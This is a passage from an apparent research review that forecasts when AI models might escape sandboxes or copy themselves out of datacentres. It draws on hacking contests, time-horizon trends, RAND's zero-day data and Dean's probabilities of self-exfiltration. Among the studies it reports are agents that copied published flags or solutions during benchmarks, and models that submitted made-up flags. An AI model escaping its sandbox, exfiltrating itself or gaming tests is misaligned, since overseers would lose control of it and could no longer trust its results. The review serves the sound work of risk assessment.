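The DiceCTF and Insomni'hack results have a different weakness as evidence because people were supervising the models. A player who notices that a model has gone down a dead end can redirect it, but a model escaping from a sandbox has no such help. Macaulay and colleagues also rely mainly on observation, their own play and three interviews, so their account is a better guide to which kinds of puzzle models can now solve than to exact success rates.

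#### How organisers responded

Organisers reacted in several ways, and Macaulay and colleagues find that no single measure was enough. Some national finals banned AI and had supervisors walk around the room. The UK Cyber Team's final also gave players locked-down laptops that blocked even copy and paste. One competitor still reached an AI feature through a search page, which the organisers caught by inspecting network traffic. LakeCTF, also held in person, banned search engines and automatic code completion as well.

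Such rules are very hard to enforce online, where most qualifying rounds take place. KalmarCTF created a separate scoreboard, without prizes, for players who declared that they had not used AI. The 2026 qualifiers for the contest at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, allowed teams to use AI as an aid but not to solve a puzzle outright, and asked them to declare how much they had used it. Other organisers tried to write puzzles that models could not solve. That worked for a while, but later models can learn from published solutions.

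RitzSec, an online contest, enforced its rules most thoroughly. It allowed limited help from AI but not fully automated solutions. The organisers banned about a hundred teams afterwards. They required teams in line for prizes to explain their solutions in writing, and interviewed the top teams about the hardest puzzles. They also looked for made-up flags, which models sometimes submit and people almost never do. They treated unusually fast solving times only as a reason to look more closely.

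These changes matter for forecasting because researchers use contest records to find out how long people take to solve puzzles. Macaulay and colleagues report that at recent qualifiers, teams with AI were the first to solve some intermediate puzzles, and did so faster than any human plausibly could. Solving times from open online contests in 2026 therefore no longer measure human speed. Researchers can use older contests instead, but many of those puzzles and their solutions have been online for years, so models may have seen them in training.

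### What moves a team up a scoreboard

Speed helps in nearly every contest. AI vs. Humans used it to break ties, and the AI Cyber Challenge gave a last-minute result half the points of an immediate one. This favours models because they read and write quickly, although a few human teams kept pace with the agents at Palisade's event. Some of those players told Petrov and Volkov that they had years of contest experience and recognised the standard techniques.

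Teams also gain by working on many puzzles at once. The agent that Macaulay and colleagues built started a separate solver for each puzzle, which a team of four people cannot do. Teams with more money can run more solvers, and one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on models at a European contest in October 2025.

Models also gained points from familiar puzzle types, doing best on the kinds of problem with the most published solutions. They did well even on browser exploitation, which humans find very hard, because it attracts so much public research. A model can therefore rank high by knowing many published techniques, even if it has little ability to invent new ones.

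Unlike a contest, an escape attempt presents the model with one target, and solving other problems quickly does not help if it can't solve that one. A team that solves only the hardest puzzle in a contest will finish far below a team that solves all the easy ones, but may be more likely to break out of a sandbox. The hardest puzzle a model solved without help is therefore a better guide to its ability to escape than its rank.

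### Four ways to measure human time

Time horizons don't use ranks, but they depend on whose solving times researchers count. Suppose five teams attempt a puzzle in a weekend contest. Three solve it, after two, five and seven hours, and the other two never do. The fastest solve took two hours, the median among the solvers is five, and the median among all five teams is seven. If a model solves half of the puzzles like this one, its horizon could be two, five or seven hours. Any error in the human times shifts the model's horizon in the same direction.

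#### First solves

Many contests record when the first team submitted the flag, which players call "first blood". Peters (2025), a software engineer who made an early estimate of hacking time horizons, used these times for the puzzles in Cybench. The hardest puzzle took the first team about 25 hours.

The first team to finish is the fastest of all those that tried, so its time is much shorter than a typical expert's. Several members may also have worked together, so two hours on the clock could be six hours of labour. However, the clock keeps running while a team sleeps or works on other puzzles, which can make the recorded time too long. Peters agreed with a reader that first solves had probably made his human times too short overall.

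#### Timed professionals

Researchers can instead pay professionals to do the task under the same conditions as the model and time them. The researchers then control who takes part, what tools participants have and when timing starts. But this is expensive, so each task usually gets only a few people, and long tasks may get none. Peters could not arrange it for what he calls a hobby project, though he did some very short tasks by hand.

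The main bias in average solving times comes from leaving out people who give up, which makes a task look easier than it is. A time limit has the same effect because it removes the slowest successes. Unfamiliarity makes a task look harder, since an outsider may spend hours learning how a program works, while someone who attacks that program for a living could start at once.

#### Experts' estimates

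When nobody has been observed doing a task, an expert can estimate how long it would take. AISI's figure of 20 hours for its corporate network range is one such estimate. Experts can estimate times for tasks of any length, so the figures for the longest tasks tend to be estimates, and these are the hardest to check. An expert who has already seen the solution may also underestimate how long others would spend on wrong ideas.

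Peters had no recorded times for most of his puzzles. He estimated a few himself, had an AI model extend the estimates to the rest, and reviewed the results. He admits he relied more on the model as the tasks got longer and harder. He also used first-solve times from Cybench as reference points, so any bias in them spread to his estimates for the other contest puzzles. In November 2025, Peters announced plans to pay a security expert for new estimates and compare them with first-solve times where they exist.

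#### Scoreboard medians

Hack The Box measures the median time participants take from first opening a puzzle to submitting the flag. Petrov and Volkov used these medians for their one-hour horizon. The median reflects a more typical participant than the first solve does, and it comes from far more people than researchers could afford to hire.

The median still covers only people who submitted a flag. Almost everyone who tries an easy puzzle may solve it, while only the strongest players solve a hard one, so the hard puzzle's median comes from a more skilled group and the gap in difficulty looks smaller than it is. Breaks count as working time, which pushes the figures up. The contests were also open to anyone, from casual players to professionals. Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation, counting different shares of the top teams as experts, and the horizon stayed within the same order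 of magnitude.

That is reassuring about the choice of people within one contest, but much less so about comparisons across studies. A few months after Palisade's events, Peters put the horizon of the best models at six minutes, a tenth of what Petrov and Volkov had found. The gap is partly due to different human times and partly due to the agents, because Palisade's entrants had tuned theirs for a contest while Peters gave each model one attempt and at most 25 tool uses. A factor of ten is a little over three doublings, which would move a forecast date by about 17 months at the five-month doubling time that Peters estimated. Trend lines such as those of AISI and the research group Lyptus also depend on their human times.

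### RAND's trial with novices

The largest recent timed experiment with human participants studied non-experts. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out whether AI helps less skilled attackers. In Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of linked steps. A randomly chosen half could use AI models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

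AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained participants, but most of the study's estimates of its effect were not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI access were refused at least once, and 40% of the people refused had to follow up at least three times.

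After the trial ended in January 2026, RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in model fees in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in mainly when a process hung. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now solve challenges that most of the participants could not.

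The difference between the two studies is too large to be due to chance, but it has more than one cause. The models in the later study were newer, and they carried out the attack themselves, whereas participants in the earlier study asked a chatbot for advice and typed the commands. RAND also saw one model use progress that another had left on a target, so at least one solve did not start from scratch.

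The trial does not establish how long humans need for the harder chains, because nearly all participants failed to finish them in eight hours. They might have needed ten hours or several months of training, and a professional might have finished within a few hours. An agent that takes less than an hour has clearly beaten these participants, but the trial does not show by what factor, or how the agent compares with an expert.

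### How long does a real zero-day take?

Contests and trials use prepared tasks, but the time experts take to find and exploit an unknown flaw in real software is more relevant to the forecast. The best public data come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits. Its records run from 2002 to 2016 and come from a single group of professional vulnerability researchers, code-named BUSBY.

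For 159 of the exploits, BUSBY had recorded when its researchers found the vulnerability and when they had a fully working exploit. The median gap was 22 days. The fastest took one day and the slowest took 955. Almost a third were ready within a week and 71% within 31 days, while 10% took more than 90 days.

These are calendar days, and researchers may not have worked on the exploit throughout. A researcher might put a difficult flaw aside for months until a customer wanted it. If one person worked full time, 22 days would come to about 125 working hours, ten times the length of the longest task in the suite AISI uses to measure time horizons.

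Comparing the 22 days with the two hours that models had in ExploitGym doesn't show that models are many times faster than professionals, because BUSBY's exploits had to work reliably, and some customers wanted them to work on several versions of a program. The two slowest exploits took so long because of problems with reliability. A model in a contest or one trying to escape only has to succeed once. In that respect, 22 days probably overstates the work an escape would take. But software defences have changed since 2016, which may have made the same work slower.

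The larger problem is that BUSBY's records begin after the researcher has found the flaw, so they leave out the time spent searching for it. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that the search generally takes longer than writing the exploit, but nobody gave figures.

The records also cover only projects that succeeded. If a researcher spent three months on a program and found nothing usable, the data leave out that time. Even a complete list of search times for the 159 exploits would therefore make finding an exploit look faster than it is.

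Estimating search time from successful searches alone can give a figure that is far too low. Suppose ten equally skilled researchers each examine a sandbox for up to 30 days. One finds a usable flaw after 10 days, another finds one after 20, and the other eight find nothing. The median of the successful searches is 15 days. But the ten spent 10 + 20 + (8 × 30) = 270 days searching and found two flaws, or one for every 135 days. If the chance of success is the same each day, a researcher would need about 94 days (135 × ln 2) for an even chance of finding a flaw, which is about six times the median of the successful searches.

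The calculation also assumes that there is a flaw to find and that the tenth week of searching is as productive as the first. Both assumptions could be wrong for a small, well-examined sandbox. A forecast needs the share of experts who break a given barrier within a day, a week or a year, and nobody can estimate that share without records of failed searches.

Five of BUSBY's exploits attacked barriers of this type. Their targets were virtual machines or hypervisors, the software that keeps virtual machines apart and that many sandboxes use. Ablon and Bogart advised defenders to rely on physical rather than virtual isolation. Five successes in fourteen years show that experts could break such barriers, but we can't tell how hard it was because we don't know how often BUSBY tried.

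In the study, other people discovered and disclosed only about 5.8% of the vulnerabilities in BUSBY's stockpile over a typical year, which is indirect evidence about the search. Ablon and Bogart point out that the low rate could mean either that flaws are so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, or that flaws are very hard to find. A model with an expert's skill might need only days to find its own way out of a sandbox if flaws are plentiful, but could search for months without success if they are hard to find.

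## How are scores turned into dates, and how far do the forecasts disagree?

Most published trends in AI hacking skill rely on a method that METR introduced in 2025 for programming tasks. The method converts a model's results on many tasks into one length of time, called the time horizon, and then extends the trend in horizons into the future. Researchers who have applied it to hacking roughly agree that horizons have recently doubled about every five months. Forecast dates based on their work can still differ by years because they also depend on the starting horizon and on how difficult the forecaster thinks an escape would be.

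### From task results to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. They timed people with relevant experience on a range of software tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of completing tasks that took people that long.

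The calculation has five steps:

1. Assign each task a length, which is the time a human expert needs to complete it.
2. Have each model attempt the tasks, and record its successes and failures.
3. For each model, fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% (or 80%). This is the model's horizon.
5. Plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates, and fit an exponential curve.

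The curve in step 3 comes from exam design, as Peters explains. Examiners use it to compare students who have sat different papers, by giving each student an ability and each question a difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the ability, β is the difficulty, and a controls how sharply success falls off as questions get harder. METR treated models as the students and measured a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. When a task's difficulty equals the model's ability, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 50% horizon is therefore the model's ability, expressed as a length of time.

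If a model's odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles, the formula reduces to P = 1 / (1 + L/H), where L is the task's length and H is the 50% horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

The exponential curve in step 5 is

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months. Researchers fit it only to models that were among the best when they came out, because a weak model released late would make progress look slower than it was.

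Using an 80% success rate instead of 50% gives a later date but doesn't necessarily change the growth rate. In the simple case above, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it is two doublings behind. AISI estimated in November 2025 that both horizons were doubling every eight months. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach any given length 16 months after the 50% horizon.

### The hacking trends

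#### Peters and Lyptus

Peters used 552 tasks from five benchmarks for his mid-2025 estimates of a six-minute 50% horizon and a doubling time of about five months. The tasks ranged from one-line commands that take an expert about a second to the 25-hour puzzle in Cybench.

An exponential curve fitted Peters's data closely, with an R² of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect fit). But the fit used only seven models, and the two oldest, GPT-2 and GPT-3, never attempted the capture-the-flag puzzles. Peters gave them zeros, which they probably would have scored. The small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger models he counted as the best of their time. He attributed this to chance, since each model had one attempt per task and few tasks were longer than ten minutes.

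Peters also projected that the horizon could grow from six minutes to a full week in a little over five years. With a doubling time of exactly five months, the formula gives four and a half years for a 168-hour week and about three and a half for a 40-hour working week. A forecast in "days" or "weeks" can therefore shift by almost a year depending on how many hours the forecaster counts in each.

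In *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), Peters announced a larger study with more models, repeated attempts and real software vulnerabilities as well as puzzles. The work led him to form Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit (*3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*), which published its results in 2026. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) reports that the study used 291 tasks and that ten security professionals helped calibrate the human completion times. The 50% horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

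If Peters's six minutes had doubled every five months, the horizon would have been about 18 minutes when Opus 4.6 came out eight months later, in February 2026. Lyptus measured 3.2 hours, more than ten times that. Most of the difference probably comes from the new tests and the new figures for how long humans take. At Lyptus's rate of growth, the horizon would have been a little over an hour in June 2025, which is close to what Petrov and Volkov found at Palisade's contest. Combining Peters's horizon with Lyptus's would give a doubling time of about seven weeks, and forecasts based on it would be far too early.

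Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for the best models since 2019, and 5.7 months for those since 2024. The second figure is close to Peters's five months, but the two results aren't independent, because Lyptus used all five of his benchmarks, plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym.

Lyptus also tested larger token budgets. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had ten million tokens instead of two million. With the same model, the larger budget added 1.8 doublings, equal to about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus estimated.

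#### AISI

AISI's trend is a better check on Lyptus because AISI uses its own task suite. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, it estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

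Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

Revising the doubling time from 8 to 4.7 months moves the forecast in this example forward by almost two years. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A 24-hour task is 90 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 6.5 times to reach it. That would happen in early 2030 at eight months per doubling, or in spring 2028 at 4.7 months.

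AISI checked whether the 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times from 4.1 to 5.0 months, so the estimate of past growth is fairly stable, but it did not predict the next two models well.

Other uncertainties are harder to measure. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has few timings for the six longest tasks, and horizons of many hours depend heavily on those tasks. The published error bands come from repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs, so they reflect chance variation but not errors in the human times. AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

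| Study | Tasks | Human times | Example of a horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | Timed people | 110 minutes for o3 (50%) | 7 months since 2019 |
| Peters | Hacking, 552 tasks | Mostly estimates made with AI help | 6 minutes for the best models (50%) | About 5 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking, 291 tasks | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex (50%) | 9.8 months since 2019; 5.7 since 2024 |
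| AISI | Hacking, AISI's own suite | Over a third timed, the rest estimated | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (80%) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

Growth looks faster when researchers measure it from a later start date. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizons for software tasks have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, while METR's own estimate for 50% horizons since 2019 is seven months. A shorter window reflects current progress better, but it contains fewer models, so each one affects the estimate more.

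The similar rates for hacking and software suggest that the trend isn't specific to one set of tasks. But the forecasts aren't independent. Peters expects both trends to have the same causes, including larger models, better training and more computation while a model is working on an answer. If those gains slowed, every trend in the table would slow too.

### A worked example

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster also has to choose a target. The following example is an illustration of the arithmetic, not a forecast. Rearranging the exponential formula gives

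T = d · log2(X / H0)

where X is the length of the target task in expert hours and T is the number of months until the horizon reaches it.

GPT-5.3 Codex has a horizon of 3.1 or 10.5 hours, depending on its token budget. If getting out of a sandbox is as hard as a task that takes an expert 24 hours, about the length of the hardest Cybench puzzle, the 3.1-hour horizon would have to grow by a factor of 7.7, or 2.95 doublings. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that would take about 17 months. Starting from 10.5 hours, it would take about 7 months.

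The median exploit in RAND's study of professional exploit writers took 22 days, or 176 hours if they worked eight hours every day. If the task takes that long, the horizon would reach it in about 33 months starting from 3.1 hours, or 23 months starting from 10.5 hours.

The table also shows the results for AISI's two doubling times. AISI measured those at 80% reliability and on different tasks, so these columns show only how much the answer depends on the doubling time.

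| Target | Starting horizon | Months if d = 4.7 | Months if d = 5.7 | Months if d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 10.5 hours | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| 24 hours | 3.1 hours | 14 | 17 | 24 |
| 176 hours | 10.5 hours | 19 | 23 | 33 |
| 176 hours | 3.1 hours | 27 | 33 | 47 |

Counted from February 2026, the forecasts in the middle column fall in September 2026, July 2027, January 2028 and November 2028. All four are later than the OpenAI incident of July 2026.

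The forecast date depends about as much on the choice of target as on the trend. At 5.7 months per doubling, raising the target from 24 to 176 hours delays the date by 16 months. Starting from 3.1 hours, switching from the fastest to the slowest trend in the table delays the date by 10 months for the 24-hour target and 19 months for the 176-hour target. More test results could narrow the range of doubling times, but they would not show which target is right.

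There is little evidence for either target. The 22 days don't include the time spent finding the flaw. If finding it took twice as long as those 22 days, the total would be 528 hours and the forecast date would be nine months later. If the researchers took weekends off during the 22 days, the date would be three months earlier.

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the target, so an error in the target has a limited effect on the date. As long as growth stays exponential, a target that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by 19 months. If doubling times keep getting shorter, as AISI's did, a forecast with a fixed doubling time will give dates that are too late.

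#### Is 50% the right point to use?

The date on which a model's chance of success reaches 50% could be much too late as a warning, because one success in thousands of runs is enough for an escape. A company deciding whether to give work to a model, by contrast, wants it to succeed most of the time.

On the simple curve from earlier, in which the odds of success halve when a task gets twice as long, a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours would have a 1.7% chance of completing a 176-hour task. In 100 independent attempts, it would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. By that standard, GPT-5.3 Codex would already have been capable of the harder task in February 2026, 33 months before the date in the table.

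That result is almost certainly too pessimistic. Attempts on the same target are not independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea may fail every time. The steepness of the curve is also invented, and this far from the horizon, a small change in it greatly changes the result. The suites have hardly any tasks long enough to check the curve there, since 176 hours is about 15 times the length of AISI's longest task. But the calculation shows that a developer who runs a model many times needs to know how often it succeeds on tasks well beyond its horizon, and published trends don't include that success rate.

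Peters thinks the main benefit of horizon plots is that policymakers can understand them and then ask what it would take for models to carry out attacks lasting an hour or a day. He doesn't present the plots as conclusive assessments of risk.

### A forecast with dates for a breakout

None of the trends above predicts when a model will escape. The public forecast that comes closest is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. It starts from Cybench scores and estimates how likely a model is, at different dates, to be able to take over computers in its own datacentre or copy itself out of the datacentre.

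Dean first extrapolated Cybench scores, allowing models up to ten submissions per puzzle. He expected the best model inside a leading US company to reach 80% in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026. The 80% forecast held up well. In November 2025, Peters noted that Anthropic had reported about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of Cybench, with one attempt per puzzle.

Dean then converted the scores into a "hacking horizon", the time a top team of five people would need for the tasks a model can do. A perfect Cybench score would mean that a model could solve puzzles that took the fastest team up to 25 hours. Real targets are harder because they aren't guaranteed to have a solution. Dean assumed that a team would typically have to try about five approaches, so he divided 25 by five to get a horizon of five hours. This is a sensible way to allow for the puzzles' planted flaws, but the number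 of approaches is a guess. If the horizon doubles every 5.7 months, leaving out the adjustment would bring later dates forward by 13 months.

Dean set a target using a poll of participants in an online AI security workshop in January 2025. They estimated the horizon an AI would need to copy itself out of a datacentre secured against ordinary operations by state-sponsored hackers. The group's estimate was about 303 days for this task and about 271 days for taking full control of the server the AI was running on. Dean treated both as roughly a year, or 3,000 hours. Only ten people took part, and none of them could have seen a model attempt anything similar.

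Finally, Dean lowered the probabilities to allow for the stronger security he expected companies to have by then. These are his figures for the leading US company:

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking horizon (team of five) | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Chance of taking over some computers for unmonitored work | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
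| Chance of copying itself out | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

The dates depend much more on an assumption about how much AI will speed up AI research than on the trend in hacking. Cybench cannot measure progress once models solve every puzzle, so from then on Dean tied the hacking horizon to that speed-up. In the scenario, the speed-up grows from a factor of 2 in December 2026 to 1,000 a year later. As a result, the horizon doubles about every five or six weeks until August 2027 and about every two weeks after that.

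With Lyptus's doubling time instead, a five-hour horizon in December 2026 would grow to 3,000 hours in spring 2031. Dean predicts that it will reach that length around October 2027. The difference of three and a half years comes entirely from Dean's assumption that AI will greatly accelerate its own development, which is a separate and much-disputed forecast.

The percentages also assume that the model tries. Copying itself out is much harder than escaping a sandbox. Dean expected the best models to be about eight terabytes by the end of 2026, and a model would have to move all of that to storage elsewhere.

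Dean's method still has an advantage over a plain horizon trend because it allows for changes in security. In his December 2027 figures for the leading Chinese company, hacking ability alone would imply a 50% chance of a model copying itself out. He cut this to 10% because he expected the company to have very strong security by then. A forecast that fixes the target at 24 or 176 hours cannot include such improvements.

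### General capability and expert judgement

Dean's link between research speed and hacking is one way to forecast hacking skill from general capability. Another is to regress hacking scores on a capability index, a single number that combines results from many benchmarks. The forecaster estimates how hacking scores have risen with the index, projects the index into the future, and converts the projected values into hacking scores.

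An index can keep rising after any one hacking test has saturated, and it averages out the quirks of individual tests. But forecasters can only fit the regression to scores within the range that the hacking tests can measure, so it is least reliable for the strongest models. It can also miss the effects of specialised training. For example, an index of general ability would probably not predict GPT-5.5-Cyber's large lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. Even a good regression only predicts when models will reach a given score, and the forecaster still has to decide what score an escape requires.

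Experts can help with that decision by estimating what a score means for the real world. Murray and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study in which experts used Cybench results to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack scenario. SaferAI, a non-profit, later built more detailed risk models that also connect benchmark scores to harm. An attack involves several uncertain steps, and this approach makes the assumption about each one explicit so others can challenge it.

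These models, though, estimate how much AI adds to the number, success or cost of attacks by people who use it, and do not estimate when an AI will escape. Someone could build a similar model for escapes by asking experts to estimate the chance that an AI with a given score finds a flaw in a given sandbox. But without records of failed searches, the experts would have little evidence for their estimates.

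### The British government's assessment to 2028

Analysts at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) combine classified intelligence with research and industry knowledge, and give their conclusions as judgements. They don't publicly extrapolate scores. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) looks ahead to 2028.

The agency expects that by then attackers will likely be using AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology on a large scale, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. In its assessments, the NCSC uses a standard scale from the British intelligence profession, on which "likely" means a 55–75% chance and "highly likely" means 80–90%. If RUSI kept the agency's wording, the forecast has both a date and a probability, which none of the horizon trends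 has.

The NCSC's forecast for 2028 concerns a very different event, in which human attackers choose the targets and exploit flaws that the owners could have fixed, so it could prove right whether or not any model ever escapes.

Other official warnings from 2026 also concern attacks by people. In November, the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years and named China as probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to help attackers work faster, more efficiently and at a larger scale, but not to change their goals much.

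The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, attributed the danger to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit in far greater numbers, rather than to new kinds of attack. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports his example of the Linux kernel, whose developers patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. This suggests the kernel had many flaws, although many of them may have been useless for an escape, and each patch leaves one fewer for a model to find. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, so the number of flaws found is a poor guide to when people will exploit them.

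The shortest official timescale came in June, when the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* describes this as models becoming able to overcome prevailing security know-how. Neither version specifies what a model would have to do, so it would be hard to tell later whether the warning was correct. An operator could take it as a reason to hurry, but it is too vague to plan a schedule around.

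Official judgements can also become outdated quickly. In December, about a month after its warning about infrastructure, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). That month, AISI also published results from Zero Energy, a range it had developed in consultation with the NCSC and given stronger security controls than The Last Ones.

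## How much does a score depend on the way the test is run?

Every horizon trend is based on success rates, which depend on the test conditions. Testers decide how long the model may work, what software it runs in, what counts as a solution and whether the developer's safeguards stay on. Any of these choices can change a score more than a new model release does.

### How much effort the model may spend

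Until late 2025, testers had little reason to give models very large token budgets. Models lost track of what they had tried or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how models released in November 2025 changed this. AISI and Irregular each ran older and newer models on some of their private hacking tasks with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

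Both generations did better with larger token budgets, but the newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as too hard for them.

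AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. If a doubling adds five points, for example, a gain of 20 points takes four doublings, or 16 times as many tokens. AISI saw a similar pattern on its cyber ranges, where increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

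Single attempts were still cheap. At 50 million tokens, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, though a few approached $100. Testing becomes expensive because many tasks are each repeated many times. Irregular therefore suggests looking at the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets, because hardly any attempts succeed, and at very large ones, because much of the money is spent on attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is useful to someone planning attacks or tests, but it is little help in predicting escapes, because a model doesn't pay for its own tokens and is limited by how long the operator lets it run.

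In this study, AISI could not fully separate the effect of the models from the effect of the software around them, and it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. AISI also notes that METR's results suggest large budgets may help less on some software tasks.

#### Why AISI keeps a low cap

AISI measures its time horizons under a cap one-twentieth the size of the budget in that study. It keeps the cap low and uses a simple scaffold so that it can compare models released years apart and still have some failures to measure. These choices make the horizons too short. Without the cap, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at the one long task it had sometimes failed. In Lyptus's tests, a larger budget raised one model's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours.

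The same spending limit can also lower some models' scores more than others'. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models on Cybench with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then worked out which attempts would still have succeeded with a limit of $0.80. The higher limit raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 by 18.8 percentage points and that of DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap Chinese model, by 10.3. It added only 2.6 points for GPT-5.5, which solved most of the puzzles for less than $0.80 anyway.

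### Scaffolds, tuning and partial credit

Palisade's contests showed how much the software around a model can matter. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much someone could improve an agent on a small budget, without help from experts or a stronger model. Their starting agent, which combined the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder with an existing scaffold, had an average success rate of 58% per attempt on 36 puzzles from InterCode-CTF. Eight GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for eight hours), costing less than $36, raised its score by more than 40% relative to that baseline, which puts it above 81%.

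Part of the gain comes from counting differently. The baseline is the average for a single attempt, whereas a puzzle counts as solved in the improved score if any of several attempts succeeds. If every attempt at every puzzle had an independent 58% chance of success, allowing a second attempt would raise the score to 82%. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so repetition helps less than that, but some of the improvement would occur even if the agent were no better.

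Wei and colleagues count repeated attempts because a real attacker can often make them too. They distinguish targets that the attacker can reset from those that remember earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures. The small budget improved results much more on targets that can be reset. A sandbox could be either kind. A model may be able to keep trying if nobody is watching, but have only one chance if a failed attempt raises an alarm.

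The best models of 2026 can't gain 40% on InterCode-CTF because it is too easy for them, but the experiment is still a reason to treat a low score as a lower bound until testers have tried to raise it. GPT-5.2-Codex did poorly when Irregular tested it on long attack scenarios, but Irregular's *Model Evaluation* says that other scaffolds and more elicitation might be necessary to find the model's upper limit.

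Partial credit, which ExploitBench and AISI's ranges also give, can reveal ability that a pass/fail score would miss. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from ten deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any of them. The researchers then gave credit for intermediate steps, and the best of ten mid-priced models completed 35% of these on average.

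### What makes scores too high

#### Published solutions

A model may have seen published solutions in training, and with web access it can also look them up during a test. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested three older models on NYU CTF Bench, whose puzzles date from 2017 to 2023, and in five live contests in 2025, whose puzzles were new. The models solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the new ones. The new puzzles may have been harder, so *CTFusion* also tested two of the models on the old puzzles with an instruction not to use prior knowledge of them. Their success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using some legitimate knowledge, which would make the effect of contamination look larger than it is.

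Web access had a bigger effect, raising one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%. Lee and colleagues found 71 cases in the records where the agent had copied a flag or used a published solution. In one, it got the flag from a public software package that contained the answers to the whole benchmark.

Contamination can be much rarer than this. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's old test records for cheating. In at least 0.3% of the Cybench records, the model succeeded by relying on a solution it had found online. CAISI found three of these cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it had tested.

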